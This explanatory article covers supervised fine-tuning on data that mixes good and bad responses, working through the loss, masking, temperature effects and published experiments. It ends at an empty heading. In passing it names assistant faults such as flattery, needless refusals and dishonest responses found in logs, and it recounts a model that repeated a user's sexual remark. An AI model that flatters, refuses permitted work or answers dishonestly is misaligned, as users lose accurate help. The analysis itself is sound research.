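# Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of good and bad responses

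## The standard fine-tuning loss and the data it is given

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, usually as the first training stage after pretraining. In its ordinary form, SFT raises the probability of every response in the dataset. This is appropriate when people have written or checked the responses with care. But many datasets also contain bad responses, which the developer would not want the model to repeat because they are wrong, unhelpful, flattering or harmful, regardless of what the user thought of them. *Mixed data* means a training set that contains both good and bad responses, without labels to distinguish them.

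What a model learns from mixed data depends first on the loss, the number that training minimizes. The standard loss is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, so that the model gives a high probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text.

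A pretrained model continues a prompt and may not answer it. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A pretrained model may continue the prompt as a list of questions, asking next for the capitals of Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning on instructions and responses, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

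Before SFT, developers put each conversation into a fixed format called the chat template. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and whether it comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. This turns the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, to which SFT applies the same loss formula as pretraining.

### The loss, worked by hand

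Write $x$ for the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response in the dataset. The loss on that response is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. The model writes nothing of its own during this calculation. The training program feeds it the recorded response and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

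Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the recorded response is "It is Paris", followed by an end marker. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sum looks like this:

| Target token | Probability | Loss, $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end marker | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Whole response** | | **1.07** |

Now suppose the dataset contains "It is Lyon" instead, and the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.02. The loss is 3.91 for that token and 4.76 for the whole response. The calculation is the same for both responses. The higher loss reflects only that the model gave this response a lower probability, and training then reduces that loss.

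Each line of the table enters the total with a weight of one, which is why the standard loss is also called *uniform* cross-entropy. "Is" counts as much as "Paris", even though "Paris" carries the whole answer and "is" carries next to nothing. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual version of the formula, which adds up the loss over all responses and divides by the total number of response tokens. A 400-token response therefore supplies a hundred times as many terms as a four-token one, so a long bad answer can easily outweigh a short good one.

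### What one training step does

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each number in the model changes. For the scores at a single token position the gradient has a very plain form. Let $z_k$ be the score of vocabulary token $k$ and $p_k$ its predicted probability. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the observed token,} \\ p_k & \text{for every other token.} \end{cases}$$

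A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of the observed token in proportion to $1 - p$ and lowers the score of each other token in proportion to that token's own probability.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the observed token. A training step changes the four scores by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, times the step size. These changes add up to zero, so the third token's score rises by as much as the other three fall combined. With a step size of 1, far larger than real training would use, the third token's probability goes from 0.20 to about 0.43. The tokens pushed down may include good alternatives. Li and colleagues point out that training on "I like coffee" also pushes down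 "tea". The process has no natural stopping point until the observed token's probability reaches 1.

In the example about France, the push on "Paris" is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 and the push on "Lyon" is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the wrong answer gets almost five times the push of the right one. Although the loss weights all tokens equally, it pushes hardest on those the model found least likely. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, regard this as both the strength and the weakness of the standard loss. A token may be improbable because the model has yet to learn something true, in which case a large push is useful. It may also be improbable because the data is wrong and the model was right. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the probability, which is low in both.

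The gradient above describes a single position. A real training step changes parameters that all examples share, so the probability of a particular token can fall even when its own term raises it. Wang and colleagues followed individual tokens and found such drops throughout training, with a larger share of tokens becoming less likely over the first hundred steps than over the first ten. Training on any one response alone would make that response more likely, but when good and bad responses conflict, the outcome depends on their balance across the whole dataset.

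### Which tokens count: the loss mask

A stored conversation contains the user's words as well as the assistant's, and a developer seldom wants a model that writes user messages. The standard remedy is a loss mask, a 0 or 1 for each token that switches its term off or on:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y$ covers the whole conversation. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) fine-tunes a model on dialogues that include calls to software tools. It sets $m_t$ to 1 for the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, and to 0 for user messages and tool results. The model still conditions on the masked tokens but isn't trained to predict them.

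Whether the mask is on depends on the software and on how the developer has stored the data. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, has about 3 million downloads a month according to the company's *TRL v1.0*, so its defaults affect many projects. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, if the dataset keeps prompt and completion in separate fields, the trainer computes the loss on the completion alone by default. If the dataset stores each conversation as a single list of messages, the trainer computes the loss on the entire sequence, including user turns, unless the developer sets `assistant_only_loss`. Chat records tend to come in the second form. By contrast, the recipe in Thinking Machines' *Chat SFT*, part of the documentation for a training service, trains on assistant turns.

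In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a thread of notes on the forum LessWrong, Marks calls forgetting the mask by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research. Marks also describes a case from industry, in which a friend trained a customer-service model in 2021 without masking the customers' turns. While the friend was demonstrating the model to a potential buyer, it produced an extremely inappropriate sexual comment. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once sent that comment to the model. This is a single secondhand story, and one reader of the thread doubted that training on both sides of a conversation is harmful in general, since training on related side tasks often improves a model. Still, the mechanism is clear enough, because a model trained without a mask is trained to produce the customers' messages as well as the replies.

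The RLHF Book describes two common practices for conversations with several turns: computing the loss on only the final assistant message, or on every assistant message. The choice matters for mixed data. If the assistant gives a wrong answer, the user objects and the assistant then gets it right, the first practice trains only on the correction, while the second also trains on the wrong answer with full weight. A popular variant of the first practice does the same as the second, because it splits a long conversation into several examples that each end at a different assistant message.

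Weighting prompt tokens 0 and response tokens 1 is a convention, and possibly not the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of prompt and response weights, for a total of 525 runs. The conventional weights did not have the best average score over five benchmarks for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best combination beat them by a relative 6.55% on average. This figure somewhat overstates the advantage of other weights, because the best combination was picked from the 35 using the same benchmarks. These weights depend on whether a token is in the prompt or the response, so tokens in good and bad responses still count the same.

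### Curated demonstrations and mixed data

None of this is a defect when the responses demonstrate what the developer wants. Definitions of SFT usually include that condition. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, refers to a curated dataset and a target distribution of desired behaviours, and Li and colleagues refer to high-quality prompt-response pairs. LIMA, one of the datasets in the experiments of Chatterjee and colleagues, comes close to this ideal. It contains about a thousand carefully selected pairs from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, plus some that its makers wrote themselves. With data like that, making every response token more likely mostly moves the model towards the behaviour the developer wants.

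At each position, the standard loss aims for probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on all others. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, interpret this as an implicit assumption that every observed token is ideal and uniquely correct. The tokens are not uniquely correct in almost any dataset, because a good answer can usually be worded in many ways. In mixed data, some are not ideal either, which is worse because the loss then trains the model toward responses the developer does not want.

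Even carefully assembled datasets can mix good and bad responses. Large instruction datasets combine many sources, and there is little reason to expect these to be equally good. Tülu-v2, for example, has 326,000 pairs drawn from FLAN-v2, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca and Open-Orca, among others. Responses generated by a model also include that model's errors. Alpaca-Cleaned, whose 52,000 pairs were generated by OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, is a revised version of a dataset that contained problematic items. Collections of user-shared chats contain the responses that users found worth sharing, which may be incorrect.

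People can also fine-tune on the wrong dataset by mistake. Marks and colleagues released a file of honesty training data with a study of lie detection, but Marks reports that the file contained only dishonest responses. They had linked the wrong file, and believe that their own experiments used the right one. If anyone had fine-tuned on the linked file, the loss would have gone down as usual.

The RLHF Book advises that high-quality data is key, but that a model can recover from some noise in its SFT data if further training stages follow. This advice is based on practical experience and includes no figure for how much noise is tolerable.

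### What a log entry holds

The largest potential source of mixed data is the deployment log, a record of real conversations between users and a deployed model. Nobody selects the responses for quality before they are logged, and a later section discusses how many of them are bad. The responses may also come from several models of unequal strength. In WildChat, a public collection of such conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote some responses and GPT-4 wrote others. If someone trains a different model on these responses, they are *off-policy data*, meaning responses that the model in training did not write.

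Unlike a set of demonstrations, logs can include the user's reply to a response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) defines an interaction as a triple $(x, y, o)$: the conversation so far, the response, and the follow-up, which is the user's next message. A conversation with four responses, each followed by another user message, yields four triples with overlapping histories. In the follow-up, the user may report that the code crashed, point out that the format is wrong, ask for a different tone, thank the assistant or change the subject. Some responses have no follow-up. Of roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of user feedback, about 6,000 consisted of one prompt and one response. Kleine Buening and colleagues obtained around 50,000 complete triples from the other 14,000.

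Plain SFT trains on $(x, y)$ and leaves out the follow-up $o$. It has to, because the probability of each response token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the follow-up comes after all of them. In a longer conversation, the follow-up becomes part of the prompt for the next response, where it can help the model learn how to answer a complaint. It still doesn't affect the loss for the response that caused the complaint. Without a mask, the follow-up also becomes a training target, and the model learns to write complaints.

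Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate how SFT discards information with an example in which a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user repeats that the answer should be only YES or NO. A reader can tell from this follow-up that the first word of the response was fine and the rest broke the instruction. SFT gives every token of the response a weight of one, so the loss on that response would be the same without the user's objection in the log.

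## What the loss learns from a mixture, in theory

Training with the standard loss pushes up the probability of both good and bad responses to the same prompt, but these probabilities can't all rise because they add up to one. Given enough data and a large enough model, they settle at the proportions in the data, so a model trained on 30% bad responses gives bad responses 30% of the time.

### The optimum is the data distribution

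Take a prompt that occurs many times in the dataset, with a share $e$ of bad responses. To keep the algebra short, suppose there is only one good response and one bad one. If the model gives the bad response with probability $q$, its average loss on this prompt is

$$L(q) = -(1-e)\log(1-q) - e\log q.$$

The slope of this curve is $(1-e)/(1-q) - e/q$. It is negative when $q$ is below $e$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $q = e$. With $e = 0.3$ the minimum is 0.61. A model that gives the good response 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, because its loss on each bad response in the data is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6. Further training would move that model back towards giving bad responses.

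The general result is well known, and Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state it for next-word prediction. If $p^*$ is the distribution in the data and $p$ is the model's, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[-\log p(y)] = H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the data and model distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest only when the model matches the data distribution in every context that occurs in the data. A model that matches the data at each token also matches it for whole responses, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025)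 describes log loss as a coverage metric, meaning that to score well, a model has to put probability on everything that occurs in the data, which here includes the bad responses.

The result applies to each prompt separately. If 30% of all responses are bad, the rate might be 5% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, and the model would learn those two rates.

Real fine-tuning only approximates these conditions. Saunshi and colleagues show that a model whose internal vectors have fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens may match the data only in part. Limited data probably matters more. Many fine-tuning sets contain one response per prompt, so the "data distribution" for that prompt puts all its weight on that response. With enough passes over the data, the model would learn to repeat whichever response it saw for each prompt, good or bad. The bad share on the training prompts would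 still be $e$, but the theorem doesn't determine the rate on new prompts, which depends on how the network generalizes. Li and colleagues also report that fine-tuning with the standard loss often makes outputs much less varied, which they consider a worse problem in fine-tuning than in pretraining because there is so much less data.

Long outputs can also drift from the data because, in use, the model continues its own text instead of a recorded one. Small errors can accumulate and may make a long response worse than the responses in the data. For all these reasons, the bad share $e$ is a reference point, and a real model may produce bad responses more or less often than that.

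### Exchanging "good" and "bad"

Because the loss has no term for quality, a simple argument shows what training can and cannot learn.

Suppose two worlds have identical datasets, in which 70% of the responses take one approach and 30% take another. In world A, the 70% are good and the 30% are bad. In world B, the reverse is true. If training starts from the same pretrained model in both worlds and uses the same settings and random seed, the losses are the same, so the gradients and the final model are too. That model gives bad responses 30% of the time in world A and 70% of the time in world B. More data, a larger network or a better learning rate would change the model in the same way in both worlds. Any other method that used only the texts and got the share of bad responses below 30% in world A would push it above 70% in world B.

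World B can be plausible. Suppose users ask for feedback on their business plans, and 70% of the responses praise the plan while 30% point out its flaws. A developer who wants an encouraging assistant and one who wants a candid assistant could use the same dataset but disagree about which responses are bad. Swapping good and bad is stranger for matters of fact, since Paris is the capital of France whatever the dataset contains. But the training program has only the facts in its texts, including the pretraining texts. Pretraining can help by making the right answer more probable, but only if its data favoured right answers in some way.

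To tell the worlds apart, a method needs an assumption that is true in one and false in the other. The assumption could be that the most common response to a prompt is a good one, that good responses agree with each other while bad ones go wrong in different ways, or that authors write mostly about what they know. Any of these can be false. A quality label, meaning any information attached to a response about how good it is, also distinguishes the worlds, without guessing from frequencies.

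### What sampling temperature does

The assumption that the majority is right comes into play after training, usually without anyone stating it. The program that picks tokens from the model's probabilities has one main setting, the temperature $\tau$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour tokens that were already likely, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) points out that this adjustment happens separately at each token, without accounting for how the choice affects later tokens.

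Suppose first that each answer is a single token. With 70% good and 30% bad, temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.09, and the bad share becomes 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. Greedy decoding brings it to zero. If 60% of the answers are bad, the same steps make matters worse:

| Answers in the data | Bad at temperature 1 | Bad at temperature 0.5 | Bad with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
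| 70% good, 30% bad | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 40% good, 60% bad | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 70% good in ten openings, 30% bad in one | 30% | 65% | 100% |

The last row shows that a model may favor bad answers even when a clear majority of its training answers are good. The good answers open with ten different tokens at 7% each, and the bad ones all open with the same token at 30%, so the most likely first token begins a bad answer. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities before renormalizing, which gives 0.0049 for each good opening, or 0.049 in total, and 0.09 for the bad one, so the bad opening is sampled more often. Greedy decoding would pick the bad answer even with only three equally likely good openings, at 23% each. Good answers may well vary more than this, because there are usually many ways to word a helpful reply, while a stock refusal or a flattering formula tends to start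 the same way each time.

The result also depends on where the wordings diverge. Suppose that the ten good answers all begin with "The" and differ only later. Greedy decoding then picks "The", which has 70%, over the bad opening, which has 30%, and goes on to produce a good answer. Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers would instead favour the bad answer, because each complete good answer still has only 7%. At the equivalent of temperature 0.5, it would choose the bad answer 65% of the time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that token-level temperature and whole-answer sharpening differ in general. Token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of all continuations of a token and then raises the sum to a power, which favours tokens with many unlikely continuations. Whole-answer sharpening raises each continuation's probability to the power before adding,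 which favours tokens with a few likely ones. Karan and Du recommend whole-answer sharpening for reasoning problems, where in their tests it nearly matched reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers). Both procedures respond to how many wordings the answers have rather than to their quality, and token-level temperature also responds to where those wordings diverge.

One way to avoid the wording problem is self-consistency, which samples many complete responses, extracts the final answer from each and takes the most common one. This restores the comparison between 70% and 30%, but it requires extra sampling, works only for questions whose answers a program can compare, and still relies on the majority being right.

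### When a model can beat its sources

If the majority is right often enough, a model can do better than any of the people or models whose responses it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens and tested it with chess. They call the sources "experts", however weak, and assume that each of $k$ experts labels the same kinds of inputs equally often. With unlimited data and a model that can fit any function, training yields the average of the experts:

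$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

This is the mixture result again, with several authors in place of two kinds of response. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so at temperature 1 the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, and an average is never higher than the best of its members. In this setting, then, low temperature is necessary for beating the best expert. Zhang and colleagues also prove that every sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if, and only if, always choosing the likeliest answer does. (Their temperature formula applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves, so at temperature 1 it would turn 70/30 into 60/40. The limit at zero is the same as in the usual formula, and the proofs rely on that limit.)

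Whether the most likely answer is good enough depends on how the errors are distributed. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is when a single expert is right except for some share of answers chosen uniformly at random. If there are ten possible answers and the expert chooses at random 90% of the time, the right answer has a probability of 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 and each wrong one has 0.09. The expert is wrong 81% of the time, but greedy decoding from a model trained on its answers is always right. Mixing several experts can also help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two players each make the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, which is different for each player. On average, the best move has a probability of 40% and each mistake has 30%, so greedy decoding picks the best move. If both players made the same mistake, it would have 60%, and greedy decoding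 would always repeat it.

Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers on human games from the chess website Lichess, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500 in each training set. The training data included moves and results but not ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

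Low temperature helped mainly by avoiding blunders. For the 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players usually playing reasonably but making occasional serious mistakes, with different players making them in different positions.

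Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than a hundred times, players' moves varied most in the 1000 set, less in the 1300 set and least in the 1500 set. Zhang and colleagues think a 1000-rated player is something like a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one. That may be right, but three models are too few to confirm it, and a measure of variety in moves doesn't distinguish varied mistakes from varied good moves. The 1500 model may instead have reached the limit of what a network of its size can do. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size on games with an average rating of 1,690 and suggests that this was above the network's own ability. Zhang and colleagues' toy classification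 task is better evidence for the role of diversity. They directly set how much five noisy labellers disagreed, and the trained model beat the best labeller when disagreement was high and temperature low.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to fine-tuning a language model. The researchers generated text about fictional entities from simulated experts, each of whom knew a fixed share of the facts and had a random wrong entity in place of the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on ten million paragraphs of this text. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the experts, as the mixture result predicts. With greedy decoding and 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, its accuracy was above 80%. Most of the answers in the dataset were wrong, but they were spread over so many alternatives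 that the right answer was usually the most common.

Abreu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that all experts answer the same questions equally often. A model can then beat its sources even at temperature 1, if experts write more where they are more reliable. For the model to beat two experts $a$ and $b$, with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ and shares $g_a$ and $g_b$ of the responses to each input, the average of $(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)$ over the test inputs must be positive. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 100% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's, and the test covers both fields equally. Each scores 60% alone. If each writes 90% of the responses in their own field, the mixture is right 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92% of the time. People on a forum may also answer mostly in their own fields. A deployed assistant mostly answers whatever users ask, so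 its logs offer much less of this benefit, except where users take their harder questions to the better model.

### Scattered and shared errors in assistant responses

How much low temperature helps with assistant data depends on whether the bad responses to a prompt differ from each other or repeat the same mistake. The available measurements, mostly on exam-style questions, suggest that they tend to repeat the same mistake.

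Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across different companies and architectures. Replacing weak sources with strong ones should therefore produce fewer bad responses but make the remaining ones more alike, which makes them harder for a majority vote to correct.

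In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote can be less accurate than its best source and still more accurate than the average one, but for a developer who trains on mixed data, beating the average may be a modest achievement.

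Responses from a single model have the same problem. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models each generate 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Taking the majority answer lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model, because accuracy improved a lot on a minority of questions. On such hard questions, voting makes the model more consistent, but whether it is consistently right or wrong depends on the question. These models are weak by current standards, but extended reasoning does not seem to make wrong answers more varied. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's parameters. In all ten comparisons,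 two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Some of the tests had no fixed list of options, so the multiple-choice format can't be the whole cause.

Everyday conversations contain faults that exams don't measure, such as flattery, padding and needless refusals. If one model wrote most of a log, these faults are habits that recur in much the same words. Other faults, such as invented book titles and arithmetic errors, are probably more scattered and may differ each time. Greedy decoding can remove them if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. A model trained on mixed logs and sampled at low temperature would then make fewer random errors and show its sources' common habits more reliably.

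### Long bad responses

The calculations so far weighted every response equally, but the standard loss weights every token equally. If a mixture has seven good responses of 100 tokens each and three bad ones of 400 tokens each, the bad ones are 30% of the responses but supply 1,200 of the 1,900 tokens, or 63%. If the loss is about the same on every token, they also contribute about 63% of the summed loss.

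At the optimum, the model gives bad responses 30% of the time, not 63%. The model commits to a good or bad response at the first token where they differ, and each response has only one such token. The loss therefore has seven terms for a good start for every three for a bad one, all with the same weight, so it is lowest when the chance of a bad start is 30%. The other 399 tokens of a bad response teach the model how to continue a bad response once it has begun one. They appear in contexts that the good responses never reach, so they do not lower the probability of the good tokens.

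Length does matter when training is short or the network is too limited to distinguish the contexts. All tokens update the same parameters, and 63% of the tokens come from bad responses. Suppose that bad responses contain four exclamation marks per hundred tokens, good ones contain none, and the model can learn only one overall rate. That rate would be 2.5 per hundred tokens, the average over all tokens, whereas weighting each response equally would give 1.2. Features of style and tone that run through a whole response are most likely to show this effect, since they can shift before the model has learned which contexts they belong to.

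An apparent remedy is to average the loss within each response and then across responses, so that every response has the same total weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with reinforcement learning, shows that the choice comes down to a line or two of code and that many people don't know they are making it. Averaging per response evens out the totals, but it gives each token a weight of one over the length of its response. At the first token, a good response now has a weight of 1/100 and a bad one 1/400. The loss is lowest when the probability of a bad start equals the bad share of the total weight:

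$$\frac{3/400}{7/100 + 3/400} \approx 0.097.$$

Per-response averaging has thus moved the optimum from 30% bad starts to just under 10%, but only because the bad responses are longer. If the good responses had 400 tokens and the bad ones 100, it would move the optimum to 63%, while averaging over tokens would still give 30%.

*LongWriter* (2024), which fine-tuned models to write very long texts, found that averaging the loss per response gave worse results on tasks with long outputs, because each token in a long example counted for so little. It averaged over tokens instead. The difference between the two methods can depend on batch size, since training programs compute the loss on a few responses at a time. If a program divides by the number of tokens in each batch and a batch holds only one response, averaging over tokens is the same as averaging per response.

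### Inferring the author from context

The mixture result applies to each context separately, and a context often contains clues about who is writing. A trained model's rate of bad responses can therefore change during a conversation.

Suppose that a strong model wrote three-quarters of the conversations in a dataset and a weak model wrote the rest. The strong model's responses are bad 10% of the time and the weak model's 90% of the time, so 30% of all responses are bad. At the start of a conversation, nothing indicates which model is the author, and a model trained on this data gives a bad response 30% of the time. If the first response is bad, the probability that the weak model is the author rises from 25% to 0.225/0.30 = 75% by Bayes' rule, and the chance that the next response is bad is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. After a good first response, it is about 13%. Inferring the author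 makes predictions more accurate and so lowers the standard loss. The trained model will therefore tend to follow one bad response with another, even if the data doesn't label the authors.

Chess models can infer players' skill from their moves. Karvonen trained a network only to predict the next character in game records, which included no ratings. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random parameters. Karvonen then had the model play against a weak setting of Stockfish in games that began with 20 random moves. The model won 16.7% of these games, and 43.2% when Karvonen added a vector for "high skill" to its internal activity. It probably inferred from the random opening that the players were weak and predicted weak moves, although it could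 play better.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined a similar gap in Maia-2, a chess model that receives the player's rating as an input. They selected positions in which the model blundered when given a low rating but found the best move when given a high one. Classifiers could read 172 chess concepts from its internal states with about 96% accuracy, which hardly varied with the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. In these positions, learning to imitate weak players had changed how the model used the relevant knowledge without removing it. If language models behave similarly, training on bad responses need not erase the ability to give good ones, though the selection favoured this result by including only positions in which the model could find the best move at a high rating.

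The mixture result doesn't establish how a model generalizes to new prompts, which may also depend on what the model infers about the author of the responses. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that fine-tuning refines a character, the Assistant, which the model then plays. On this view, training on a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would have written it. A careless answer about tax law would then be evidence that the Assistant is careless in general, and training on it could make answers about cooking more careless too. Marks et al. present this as a useful mental model and are unsure how complete it is.

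*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, an earlier paper by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), provides some support. They fine-tuned the Alpaca model on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested it on factually unrelated questions. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it from 39% to 10%. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, the model presumably learned a general tendency to answer truthfully or not. In a separate experiment with artificial arithmetic, this kind of generalization depended on the data. A small model learned to separate true from false equations across different operations if some simulated authors were reliable on all operations and others on none. It had much more trouble when each author was reliable on a different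 set of operations.

Groups of this kind reduce the swap problem but don't remove it. If good responses share an author or a style, a model can sort the dataset into two groups, but worlds A and B contain the same two groups, and the texts don't show which one the developer wants. A model can learn to rely on one group more than the other. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), a fine-tuned model absorbed more from new statements with a tag that had earlier marked reliable information. But "reliable" meant that the tagged statements had helped to predict other training data, so in a dataset full of popular errors, a model could learn to rely on a source of those errors in the same way. Groups do reduce the amount of outside information needed. A few labelled examples may be enough to pick out the right group, whereas without groups a developer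 may have to label every response. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on true answers to a fifth of the questions worked as well as using four-fifths.

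## Experiments with a known share of bad responses

To test the mixture result most directly, a researcher collects good and bad responses to the same kinds of prompt and combines them into several datasets, each with a chosen share of bad responses. The researcher then fine-tunes the same model separately on each dataset.

### Wrong answers in four domains

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on mixtures of correct and incorrect responses. The incorrect responses were either obviously or subtly wrong in finance, health and law, and obviously wrong in coding. They trained each model for one pass over 6,000 examples. Another language model then graded the answers to 50 or 100 new questions per domain. The table below, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the percentage of answers graded poor or dangerous.

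| Domain and type of error | 10% incorrect | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 49 |
| Finance, obvious | 0 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 85 |
| Finance, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 67 |
| Health, obvious | 0 | 0 | 9 | 56 | 77 |
| Health, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| Law, obvious | 0 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 90 |
| Law, subtle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 85 |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave bad answers 4% of the time in code and never in the other domains. The paper's abstract and conclusion report dramatic losses from as little as 10% incorrect data, but the counts support its results section, which describes the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant.

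The number of answers the judge rated "excellent" did fall sharply at 10%. The original model had 89 in finance and 78 in law, but fine-tuning on data with 10% obvious errors reduced these to 16 and 9. The errors are probably not the main cause, because raising their share to 25% changed the numbers little, to 14 and 5. The drop may have occurred because the correct responses in the data were plainer than GPT-4o's own answers. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on correct data alone, and their "100% correct" point is the original GPT-4o.

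In these experiments, harm rises less than proportionally until half the data is incorrect, and steeply after that. The mixture result would give 25% bad answers from 25% bad data only at temperature 1, but Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) favours the majority answer, which roughly fits the pattern in the table, although the shift comes after the incorrect share has passed one half. GPT-4o's earlier training had already made good answers much more likely, and one pass over 6,000 examples probably didn't fully undo that. Without a test at temperature 1, the table can't show how closely the model's underlying probabilities followed the data.

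Subtle errors seem to do less damage than obvious ones at 75%, but this may be partly due to grading, since a judge that misses a subtle error would count the answer as good.

### Harmful answers and the share within a context

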